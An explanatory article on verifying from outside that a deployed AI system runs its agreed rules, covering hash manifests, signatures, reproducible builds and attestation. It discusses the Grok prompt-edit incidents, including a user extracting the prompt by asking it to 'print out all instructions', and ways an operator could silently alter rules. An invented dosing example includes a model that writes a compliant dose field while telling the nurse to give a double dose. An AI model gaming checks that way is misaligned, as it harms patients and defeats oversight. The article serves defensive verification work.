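# Confirming from outside that a deployed AI system enforces the currently agreed specification

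## How an operator can change an AI system's rules unseen

Outside verification of an AI system means checking, without taking its operator's word, that the system runs under the rules people have agreed for it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system. The rules may come from a regulator, a contract or a company's own public policy, and the agreed specification is the version currently approved by the parties entitled to decide. The operator controls the machines, so it can edit the rules at any time, and a user who sees only the system's answers may never notice.

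Four methods help outsiders catch such an edit. The operator can publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of the specification. It can also make the build reproducible, so that anyone can recompile the program and compare the result bit for bit. Remote attestation provides a signed report from the hardware about the software it has loaded. A transparency log keeps a public record of versions, and nobody can rewrite that record undetected as long as others keep checking it.

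### What fixes a system's behaviour

Several parts of a deployed chatbot or AI agent affect what it does, and an operator can change any one of them without changing the others. The weights are the numbers in the model that are set during training. The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's conversation. Filters inspect requests and answers and can block them or pass them to another model. Tool permissions determine whether the model may search the web, send an email or write to a database. Rule files hold settings that ordinary program code reads, such as a spending limit.

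Some researchers want to add more parts. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe systems that carry a quantitative safety guarantee, and they build the guarantee from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. (Their verifier is a piece of software. In everything that follows, "verifier" means whoever checks the evidence about a system: a user's device, an auditor, a regulator or another party to the agreement.)

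The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The paper gives a simple case: if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that is about 90 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. An operator who swapped in the worse world model would weaken the guarantee that much without changing the safety specification. The proposal therefore adds the world model to the things an outsider has to watch, though it is largely a research programme, and the paper concedes that formal verification is hard even for fairly simple programs.

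Rules sometimes have to change. In an agreed amendment, the parties entitled to decide approve a new text by their agreed procedure, and it replaces the old one. A silent change is an unannounced change to the running rules made outside that procedure, even if it improves them. It makes no difference to the other parties whether the operator's board ordered the change or one employee made it without permission.

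### The Grok incidents of 2025

Something close to the second case happened twice in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that the employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying...*).

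According to eWeek, outsiders found the line when an X user told Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when sourcing an answer about the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, and Grok listed them. Babuschkin took this as proof that "the system is working as it should", since xAI left its prompts open to inspection. He is partly right, because a company that had hidden its prompt better might never have received a complaint. But the discovery depended on a user asking the right question and on Grok reproducing its prompt accurately. The prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep it from appearing in answers by accident, according to The Decoder (2025).

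The May incident was more conspicuous. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone made an unauthorised modification to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, a baseball player's salary history and a wrestling match. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, but did not say who that was or how the review failed.

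People outside xAI inferred the May edit only from the absurd answers it produced. This method works poorly when an edit's answers look reasonable.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and to let the public review every change. It also promised extra checks on employees and a monitoring team working around the clock. The publishing began at once, and its first serious test came in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the prompt, The Decoder reported. The software developer Simon Willison went looking for the sentences that xAI quoted in its explanation. As Willison wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, they appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged it to make the copy automatic.

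Within days of that episode, xAI posted further prompt changes to GitHub, and in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited the company with regular releases. The updates seem to have stopped after that. As of 23 August 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, while other xAI projects had been updated that August. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. In July 2026 xAI released the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the system prompt, according to Willison (2026). For the Grok that most people use, an outsider can't tell from the repository whether xAI left the prompt unchanged for those nine months or changed it without updating the public copy.

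### Why a published prompt does not show which prompt is running

The file on GitHub is separate from the text that xAI's servers load, and only xAI's diligence keeps them the same. Even an accurate copy is incomplete. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the files in xAI's repository as templates, so software completes them before the model reads anything. Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises for the most open practice in the industry, publishes the prompts of its own apps. As of November 2025, however, the institute noted that these prompts did not apply to developers' access through the API and that the public text left out the model's tool descriptions. Operators may also add unpublished text. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, with his own system prompt, and got the right answer, so something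 had given the model the date.

Asking the model is not a much better check. When Grok 4 Heavy refused to print its prompt in July 2025, Willison first reported the refusal as a policy. He then found that it might be a display fault, and later that the text other users had extracted might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that it was impossible to tell.

The prompt is only one of the controls an operator can change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected another mechanism, such as fine-tuning, but different search results could also have caused the shift, and readers of the published prompt can't tell what did.

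In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that weakened its answers to people working on frontier AI development, and it described the mechanism itself. According to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguards would not be visible to the user and would work through prompt modification, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a small set of added weights). Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic (Goldman, 2026). After a day of protest the company apologised. Under its new policy, quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), flagged requests fall back visibly to an older model, and the API gives a reason for each refusal.

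Anthropic had disclosed this change, on one page of 319, so it was not strictly silent. But it shows that an operator can alter a model's behaviour for a small fraction of users without changing anything it has published about the model's training. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* makes this point and adds that an operator could target one political party or one person with such an intervention, and withdraw it quickly. The research group wants companies to write a "system spec" for the whole deployment instead of a specification for the model alone. That would commit companies to more, but someone would still have to check that they comply.

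### An invented example: the dosing assistant

In this invented example, a hospital group, a regulator and an operator agree on a specification for an AI assistant that recommends doses of a strong painkiller. Version 1 let the assistant recommend up to 20 mg on its own. After a review, they replaced it with version 2, which requires a pharmacist's confirmation for any recommendation above 10 mg. The limit is stored in a rule file. A language model reads the patient's notes and proposes a dose, and a checking program compares that dose with the limit before anything reaches the ward.

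Pharmacists complain about the interruptions, and the operator quietly lets doses of up to 20 mg through. It can do this in five ways:

- A: It edits the rule file, and the 10 becomes a 20.
- B: It alters the program that applies the file. The file still reads 10, but the program now compares half the dose with the limit.
- C: It replaces the model or the system prompt. The new prompt tells the model to write a 20 mg dose as two entries of 10 mg, and each entry passes an honest check against an honest file.
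- D: It sends some users to a different copy. The regulator's test account reaches a server with the 10 mg limit, and the night staff of two hospitals reach one with 20.
- E: It goes back to version 1. That file is genuine, and all three parties once approved it.

None of these would look odd on a ward. A recommendation of 15 mg is ordinary, and a nurse who gets one without a request for confirmation has no reason to suspect that the rule has changed.

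### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny edit gives an unrelated one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25. Changing 10 to 20 in a rule file would also change its hash, so anyone who compared the two hashes would see that the file had been edited.

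There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash, and security depends on nobody being able to find them. Given the approved file, an operator would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find another with the same hash. If the operator can write both files, a harmless one for approval and a harmful one for later, finding a matching pair takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still infeasible. The choice of function matters because older ones such as MD5 have failed against this second attack.

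Anyone can compute a hash, though, so a hash alone does not show who approved the file, but a digital signature does. The signer makes a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. In RSA, an early scheme, the public key is a large number n together with an exponent e, and the private key is an exponent d such that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e, modulo n, gives the number back. To sign a file with hash h, the signer computes s = hᵈ mod n. Anyone can then check that sᵉ mod n equals h, and nobody without d can feasibly produce such an s. Real systems pad the hash first because the bare formula has weaknesses. In the example, all three parties sign the hash of version 2. However, their signatures on version 1 remain mathematically valid, and silent change E relies on this.

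To rely on a signature, a verifier needs to know whose key made it. A certificate is a file, signed by an authority, that pairs a name with a public key, for example stating that a key belongs to the regulator. To check the certificate, the verifier needs the authority's key, which may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root key already stored on the verifier's device. Web browsers check a certificate chain like this each time they open a secure page. If any authority in the chain is careless or dishonest, it can certify a false pairing, and every signature will still be valid. Remote attestation uses the same kind of chain, usually with a chip maker's key at the root.

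### Six premises

Signatures can show that the three parties approved version 2, but not that the dosing assistant is using it. The claim "this system enforces the agreed rules" depends on six premises, all of which must be true. If the premises were independent and a verifier were 95 per cent sure of each, the verifier would be about 74 per cent sure of the claim.

1. The published hash covers everything that fixes the rules. If it covers the rule file alone, silent change C passes unnoticed. The usual remedy is a manifest, a list of every component with its hash.
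2. The running program is a build of the reviewed source. Reviewers read source code, but servers run the compiled version, and the halved comparison of silent change B could enter between the two.
3. The machine answering the user runs that program, with the files that belong to it. A hash of the 10 mg file is no evidence about a server that has loaded a 20 mg file (silent change A), or about a second server that only the night staff reach (D).
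4. Everyone sees the same record of versions. Otherwise the operator could show the regulator a list that ends with the 10 mg limit and show the hospitals a list with a later entry of 20 mg, and both would find that their checks succeed.
5. The version running is the one now agreed. Version 1 has a correct hash and valid signatures, so silent change E defeats any check that asks only whether a version is genuine.
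6. Running the rules makes the system keep them. This can fail when nobody has changed anything. Suppose that the checking program reads the dose field of each recommendation, and the model one day leaves "10 mg" in that field and adds in the comments that the nurse may repeat it straight away. The patient gets 20 mg, no pharmacist has confirmed it, and every hash matches.

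## Publishing a hash of the agreed specification

On the day the three parties approve version 2 of the dosing specification, the operator can publish its hash on a website or in the contract. This hash commitment binds the operator to one exact text, even if nobody else has read it. If the operator later produces a file and calls it version 2, anyone can hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. To cheat, the operator would need a different file with the same hash. Google (2017) made such a pair of PDF files for SHA-1, an older function, but nobody has done it with SHA-256.

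A commitment fixes a text, but it doesn't show who agreed to it or reveal the rules to outsiders. Signatures show who agreed, and publishing the text reveals the rules. In the dosing example, the parties can publish the rule file, sign the hash of the whole specification, and commit to any part they want to keep private.

### The manifest, line by line

The 10 mg limit is in one small file, but a dose passes through much more software before it reaches the ward, so a manifest for the dosing assistant needs at least eight lines.

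| Line | What it holds | What could change unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule file | The 10 mg limit | The 10 becomes a 20 |
| Definitions | The painkillers to which the limit applies | One brand drops off the list, and its doses need no confirmation |
| Rule-applying program | The code that compares each dose with the limit | The code compares half the dose |
| Model weights | The numbers set in training | A retrained model writes 20 mg as two entries of 10 |
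| Tokenizer | The table that turns text into the numbered pieces a model reads | Two swapped entries make the model read 50 kg as 80 kg, and it proposes a larger dose |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions | A new sentence asks for two entries |
| Filter | A program that sends requests about children to a doctor | The age limit falls from 18 to 12 |
| Tool permissions | The hospital systems the model may use | The model gains the right to write prescriptions directly, and its doses bypass the check |

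The list may still be too short, and hashing would not reveal that. The safeguards that Anthropic described for Claude Fable 5 included steering vectors and a small set of added weights. An operator can keep both in separate files, which leaves the hash of the main weights unchanged, so each would need its own line in the list. The program that loads and runs the model needs one too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a manifest with four hashes, for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the runtime software. Four can be enough, but only if the runtime hash also covers components such as the tokenizer and the filter, and someone who knows how the system is built has to check that.

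The system should load nothing that the manifest omits, which helps with forgotten lines. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, suggests that websites distributing models could reject uploads containing files that the manifest doesn't list. Exceptions to the check need the same attention. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite models skip two paths, .git and .gitattributes, which hold version-control data. Skipping them is reasonable for a download, but an operator who wanted to hide a rule would look for a path that isn't checked.

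### Canonical encoding and a single hash

Even a trivial difference between two files gives them different hashes. Windows programs traditionally end a line of text with two bytes, and Linux programs use one. If the regulator saves version 2 in an editor that converts the line endings, the text looks the same on the screen but the hash is completely different. The regulator would mistake the mismatch for evidence of tampering.

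A canonical encoding prevents such false alarms by turning equivalent versions of a file into the same bytes before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one for JSON, a common format for settings files. The scheme removes the spaces and line breaks between elements, sorts the names of settings, and writes each number in a single way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. It does not change text inside quotation marks, so a system prompt stored as quoted text would still get a new hash if its line endings changed.

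The procedure gives some different files the same hash, so it is safe only if the program that reads the rules ignores the same differences. For example, JCS rounds numbers to the precision that most programming languages use, so the product codes 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become identical. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. They also forbid giving the same setting twice in one object. Otherwise, if a rule file gave a limit of 10 and then a limit of 20, the regulator's software could use 10 and the operator's could use 20.

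Keeping two hashes is a safeguard that takes little extra work. Bicakci's design records one hash of the grant application as submitted and another of the cleaned text that the model reads, so an auditor can check the cleaning step. The dosing parties could likewise publish the hash of the raw rule file alongside the hash of the canonical one.

The operator then combines the eight hashes by putting the manifest into canonical form and hashing it. The resulting root hash changes if any listed file changes, so the three parties need to sign only that hash. Each line of the manifest has to pair a name with its hash. With a bare collection of hashes, the operator could swap the prompts for the adult and children's wards without changing the collection.

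If a verifier may see only one line, the operator can instead hash the eight lines in pairs to get four hashes, hash those in pairs to get two, and hash those together to get one. To confirm that the 10 mg file belongs to the final hash, a hospital needs the file's own line and three other hashes, one from each level. With a million lines, it would need twenty other hashes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses a hash tree like this in a system that runs language models on several parties' confidential data. One hardware signature covers everyone's results, and each party can check its own without seeing the others'.

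### Committing to a private system prompt

Operators sometimes have good reasons to keep part of a specification private. Bicakci worries that grant applicants who knew the rubric would write for the model rather than for the science. The dosing assistant's prompt might describe the patterns it uses to spot staff stealing painkillers.

Publishing a plain hash of a private text can reveal the text if it is short or easy to guess. If the dose limit were secret and the rest of the rule file known, anyone could fill in each value from 1 to 100, hash each resulting file and see which hash matched the published one. The OpenWallet Foundation, which supports open-source software for digital identity documents, illustrates the same attack with a hidden age between 18 and 100, which has only 83 possible values.

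A long system prompt is harder to guess, but someone may already have a copy and want to confirm it. Simon Willison could not tell whether the text that users had extracted from Grok 4 Heavy was its real prompt. A plain hash from xAI would have settled the question, provided the copy was exact to the last byte. That would be useful to the public, but a hospital trying to catch thieves would not want its prompt confirmed this way.

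The remedy is to add a random value before hashing. The operator draws a random number r, joins it to the prompt m, and publishes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means that one follows directly after the other. Someone who guesses the prompt correctly still can't confirm the guess without r. The OpenWallet Foundation cites a requirement of at least 128 random bits, which makes about 2¹²⁸ possibilities, and a fresh value for each item. When the regulator asks to see the prompt, the operator hands over r and m, and the regulator recomputes c. The operator can't substitute a milder prompt, because it would have to find another pair that gave the same result.

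The length of r has to be fixed in advance. Suppose the prompt begins with the instruction to write 20 mg as two entries. If r could have any length, the operator could claim that this instruction was part of the random value and present only the rest as the prompt, and the hash would still match.

Random values also make updates harder to follow. An unchanged commitment shows that the operator has committed to the same prompt as before, but a new commitment may reflect a new prompt or only a new r. An operator that hasn't changed the prompt should therefore keep the old commitment.

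None of this shows the hospitals that the secret prompt is acceptable. The instruction to split doses could have been there from the start. Someone has to read the prompt in confidence before the parties approve its commitment, and the hospitals then rely on that reader. The operator could also refuse to reveal r later, so the contract should specify when the operator must reveal it.

### Signing model weights

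The weights have received more practical work than any other line in the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A standard format followed in June. It lists every file in a model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, with a hash for each, and puts one signature over the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

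A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so the software can hash its files in parallel or hash a very large file in portions. The person checking recomputes the hashes of the files they use and compares them with the signed list. Publishers can sign with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a free service that issues certificates tied to an online identity. These certificates are short-lived, so a thief has little time to use a stolen key.

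Some organizations have begun signing models, mostly companies that distribute models for others to run. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM released signatures for its Granite models partly to get feedback. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signed models at upload under the uploader's identity. The signing software had reached version 1.1.1 by May 2026.

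These signatures protect someone who downloads a model from a distributor who may have tampered with it. The Coalition for Secure AI advises checking the signature just before loading the model into memory, which works well if the person checking also loads the model. But the operator, who is the party under suspicion, loads the dosing assistant, and the hospitals receive its answers without ever holding the weights. Sharif similarly objects, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that Sigstore signs model files in storage but does not cover what a model outputs.

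### Where the manifest runs into trouble

Suppose that version 2 tells the program to read the current limit from a page on the operator's website. The operator can raise the limit on that page from 10 to 20 without changing any file in the manifest, so every hash still matches. This defeats premise 1 completely, but the parties can fix the problem by adding the page's content to the manifest and having the program reject any content with a different hash. Duddu and He do something similar for data too large to keep in protected memory, checking it against its committed hash when it is used.

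With that fix, every update to the page amends the specification. If a national drug agency revises its list of dangerous combinations each week, the parties may prefer to put the agency's public key in the manifest and let the program accept any list the agency has signed. They would then trust the agency with part of the specification, and the program would need a way to reject older lists, whose signatures are still valid. Nobody can hash patient notes in advance because they change by the minute, so the specification has to state which fetched material counts as a rule and which is only information.

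Two parties can have the same file, with the same hash, and still interpret a rule in it differently. They might write in English that "A pharmacist must confirm any dose above 10 mg." The regulator takes "dose" to mean everything the patient receives at one time, and the operator takes it to mean each entry in the record. If the sentence is in the system prompt, enforcement also depends on how the model interprets it, and new weights can change that interpretation while the sentence stays the same.

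Adding agreed examples to the manifest leaves less room for differing interpretations. An example could state that two 10 mg entries for the same patient at the same time require confirmation. This would rule out the operator's reading in that case, but the parties won't foresee every case, so they still need someone to settle disputes about the rest.

Operators often quantise a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs faster and more cheaply. Going from 16 bits to 8 changes nearly every number, and therefore the hash of every weight file. From the hashes alone, a verifier can't distinguish this routine step from silent change C, in which the model is replaced.

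The Coalition for Secure AI wants producers to sign each derived model, including quantised ones, and to link the new signature to the old. The link records the producer's claim that one model came from the other. An auditor with access to the original weights could test that claim by repeating the conversion, if the procedure always gives the same result. Where the weights must stay secret, trusted hardware could attest to the conversion. The parties could also approve the 16-bit and 8-bit hashes together at the start. Either way, they should test the smaller model, since rounding can change a close decision and the assistant might propose a different dose. If the operator requantises every week and sends a new hash each time, the regulator may stop checking closely and be more likely to miss the substitution of a different model.

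### What a hash alone shows about changes A to E

The commitment settles what the specification was, so after an accident the operator can't produce the 20 mg file and claim that the parties had agreed to it. But a verifier who has only the published manifest can't detect any of the five silent changes, because the manifest doesn't depend on what the servers are doing.

The verifier needs copies of the running files, perhaps from an inspection or a whistleblower. If the operator supplies the copies, it can supply the approved ones. With genuine copies from a server, and a manifest that lists everything, the hashes show the following:

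- A: The rule file doesn't match the manifest.
- B: The rule-applying program doesn't match. The mismatch doesn't reveal what the new program does, and a match wouldn't show that the approved program was honest in the first place.
- C: The weights or the system prompt don't match, but a harmless requantisation looks the same.
- D: The files match if the copies come from the regulator's server. The verifier finds the 20 mg limit only by copying from a server that the night staff use.
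- E: The files don't match version 2, but every one of them matches the manifest for version 1. The verifier has to know which version is current.

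## Reproducible builds: from reviewed source to the running program

Premise 2 is that the compiled rule-applying program, whose hash the manifest lists, came from the source code that the regulator's reviewers read. Silent change B makes this premise false if the operator halves the dose during compilation.

A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a program was built from the reviewed source. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the program. The regulator can then compile the reviewed source on its own computer, hash the result and compare the hash with the manifest.

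Open source code alone gives limited assurance, because most people install a copy that somebody else compiled. A signature on a release is valid even if someone tampered with the file before it was signed. In 2020 attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and swapped a source file while the build was running. Customers received the backdoored program as an update. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues note in *Attestable Builds* (2025) that the source repository never changed, so investigators found the backdoor's origin only by examining the build machines.

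If the build had been reproducible and someone had rebuilt it on another machine, the rebuild would have given a different hash. OpenSSF's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* therefore reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for a result that somebody has independently reproduced.

### Getting the same bits twice

The operator first fixes the inputs by naming one revision of the source, pinning every outside library to a version and a hash, and recording the compiler, its version and its settings. It may also package these tools as an image that rebuilders can download.

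Two builds from the same inputs often differ. Build tools write the build time or folder path into the output, and they may process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, lists the common causes as "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps", followed by build paths and then everything else. The usual fixes are to set a fixed date, build in the same folder everywhere and sort the files. Signatures inside a program are harder to handle. For example, phone firmware may contain a signed boot loader, and typical signature schemes use a new random number each time, so the firmware changes with every build.

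*Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes Meta's work on the operating-system kernel for WhatsApp's protected servers. Lilly's team built the Linux kernel twice, hashed each of about 4,800 intermediate files, and compared the two lists to find what caused each difference. They set the recorded date, user name and machine name to fixed values, and switched off a feature that signed kernel modules with a new key at each build. In the end the two kernels had the same hash. However, these were builds of the standard public kernel, and WhatsApp's production kernel has further patches from Meta. The builds also ran on a Meta development server, so outsiders would still have to repeat the result.

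In the last step, several independent parties rebuild the program and compare hashes. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and somebody has to find the cause, which may be an overlooked timestamp.

### How far Debian has come

Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, is the largest test of the method. In May 2026 Levsen reported that independent rebuilding had matched 97.2 per cent of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, the next release, with 512 source packages still failing. The figure was 95.6 per cent for trixie, the current release, and 82.7 per cent for trixie's security updates, although the failures in the updates came from only 15 source packages.

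These rebuilds closely follow the recorded conditions of the original build. Debian also runs stress tests that deliberately vary those conditions. Gevers, of Debian's release team, acknowledged that some people call the first kind of test easy, but it tests what users want to know, which is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked new packages that fail to reproduce, and older ones that used to reproduce and no longer do, from moving into the next release (Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*). Maintainers can ask for exceptions. Even a small share of unreproducible packages matters, because an attacker needs only one. Levsen's slides show a check of one computer on which 60 of 2,268 packages failed to reproduce.

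Somebody also has to do the rebuilding. Levsen urged his audience to run their own rebuilding servers, asking "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" In June, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a tool that lets a Debian computer install a package only if enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it. Reproducibility is easier for smaller projects such as Tor Browser, a single product that people use to browse anonymously. Hugenroth and colleagues count Tor among the projects that have successfully adopted reproducible builds, though doing so took considerable maintenance work.

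Confirmations are also hard to repeat years later. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of apps from F-Droid, a store for free Android software, all of which F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those matched bit for bit, so about 78 per cent of the original set could be confirmed again (Reproducible Builds 2026, July report). Missing libraries caused most of the failures. To be able to check the dosing program after an accident in three years' time, the regulator should archive the compiler and every library on the day it approves version 2.

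### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

A matching rebuild can still contain code that appears in no source file. Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler so that whenever it recognised the source of the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another instruction that recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both instructions. He compiled this version once, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted his additions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another compromised compiler.

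*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Rebuilding doesn't expose such an attack if the regulator and the hospitals all download the same corrupted compiler, because they all get the same program with the same halved comparison, and their hashes match. The operator could even supply the compiler, since the definition of a reproducible build lets a program's authors or distributors choose the build environment. *Attestable Build Chain* (Muto and Suzaki, 2026) makes the general point that reproducible builds check whether outputs are equal, not what happened during the build.

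Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T a compiler of different origin. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X. The procedure starts with a control and then compiles twice:

1. Compile s with A. If c(s, A) differs from A, the compiler can't regenerate itself, and the comparison in step 4 would mean little.
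2. Compile s with T, which gives c(s, T).
3. Compile s again with that result, which gives c(s, c(s, T)).
4. Compare the outcome of step 3 with A, bit for bit.

The compiler from step 2 has different machine instructions from A because T translates source code in its own way. But if T translates s faithfully, the new compiler behaves as s specifies. If A is also a faithful translation of s, both compilers should turn s into the same file, so the result of step 3 should be identical to A. Thompson's compiler would fail this comparison because it contains instructions that don't come from s.

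The test assumes that T doesn't insert the same backdoor. Wheeler allows T to be slow, or even malicious, as long as its malice doesn't affect this result. An attacker who knew that the regulator would use T would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways. The test also needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, a T that can compile s, and a trustworthy machine for the comparison. A match means that s accurately represents A, but s could still be harmful, so somebody still has to read it.

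Hugenroth and colleagues object that the method leaves open where to get a trusted compiler and a trustworthy machine. One answer is the Bootstrappable Builds project, which tries to build modern systems from as little precompiled software as possible. The objection applies even more strongly to ordinary rebuilding, where everyone may be using the same suspect compiler.

### What rebuilding would have shown about xz

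XZ Utils is a compression package used on many Linux systems. In 2024 it turned out that someone who had become a co-maintainer had planted a backdoor that could compromise servers running OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login. The maintainers released the source as an archive that included pre-generated build scripts for packagers' convenience. The attacker put an extra script, build-to-host.m4, in the archive but not in the public repository.

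A rebuild from the repository would have lacked this script, so it would have produced a library without the backdoor, with a different hash from the distributed one. The mismatch might not have alarmed anyone, because archives like this one often contain generated files that are missing from the repository, and Hugenroth and colleagues doubt that the library would have come out identical on two machines even without an attack.

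A rebuild from the archive would have reproduced the backdoored program exactly. The definition of a reproducible build allows this because it lets authors or distributors decide what counts as the source. The dosing parties should therefore name the repository revision that the reviewers read, and insist that rebuilders start from it and generate every script themselves. If the attacker had committed the script to the repository, the hashes would have matched whether rebuilders started from the repository or the archive, and only a reviewer could have caught it.

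### Letting protected hardware vouch for the build

Rebuilding asks a good deal of outsiders, and it fails if the operator won't show them the source. In an attestable build, a trusted execution environment (TEE) vouches for the compilation instead. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that shields the program inside it from the rest of the machine. The prototype by Hugenroth and colleagues works as follows:

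1. The TEE starts from a publicly known software image, and the hardware records the image's hash, known as a measurement.
2. A supervising program inside the TEE opens a sandbox, a closed-off area for code that it doesn't trust. The sandbox downloads the source, and the supervisor stores the source's hash before any build script runs, so that a malicious script can't change it afterwards.
3. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished program.
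4. The hardware signs a statement containing all three hashes, and the builder publishes it in a transparency log.

A hospital can check the signature in moments without a compiler. The prototype added about 42 seconds to start-up and about 14 per cent to build time, or 62 per cent with a stricter sandbox. It built the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that had been difficult to reproduce. Building Clang, a large compiler, took 63 minutes instead of 54.

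The method also works for closed-source programs. An auditor could read the dosing program's source in confidence and publish the source's hash, and the hospitals could confirm that the program was built from source with that hash.

In return, verifiers have to trust the hardware vendor's chip design and the secrecy of the keys that sign the statements. A regulator that doubts everyone else can check an ordinary reproducible build on its own machine, but it can't avoid this trust with an attestable build. Anyone who extracted a key could sign a false statement for the program with the halved comparison. Researchers have broken the integrity protection of some TEEs, including AMD's. Hugenroth and colleagues reply that an attacker has to interfere while the build is running, and that users can reject programs built on hardware later found to be vulnerable. Rejecting those programs limits further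 harm, but it doesn't help patients who received doses before the vulnerability was discovered.

To reduce dependence on any one vendor, the paper proposes running the same reproducible build in TEEs from Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three give the same hash, a verifier needs only one of the three companies to be trustworthy, and doesn't have to know which. This approach again requires making the build reproducible. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) proposes avoiding both that work and the reliance on hardware vendors by having the compilation itself produce a mathematical proof that the program came from its source.

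### Why outsiders can't rebuild the weights

These methods cover the programs in the manifest: the rule-applying program, the filter and the software that runs the model. If a chip maker supplies part of that software only in compiled form, outsiders can record its hash but can't rebuild it from source. An operator can also publish compiled programs for researchers to examine, as Apple does for its Private Cloud Compute servers.

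The weights are the largest part of a deployed AI system that outsiders can't rebuild. A training run produces them from data and code, somewhat as a compiler produces a program from source. But developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, and repeating a large run would cost a regulator roughly what it cost the developer, often many millions of dollars. Even with the data and the money, the regulator would probably get a different file. Computers round the results of additions, so the order matters. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. In a large run, many processors add numbers in an order that can vary with timing, and training carries the small differences through many steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training somewhat, but an outsider would also need the same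 hardware and software.

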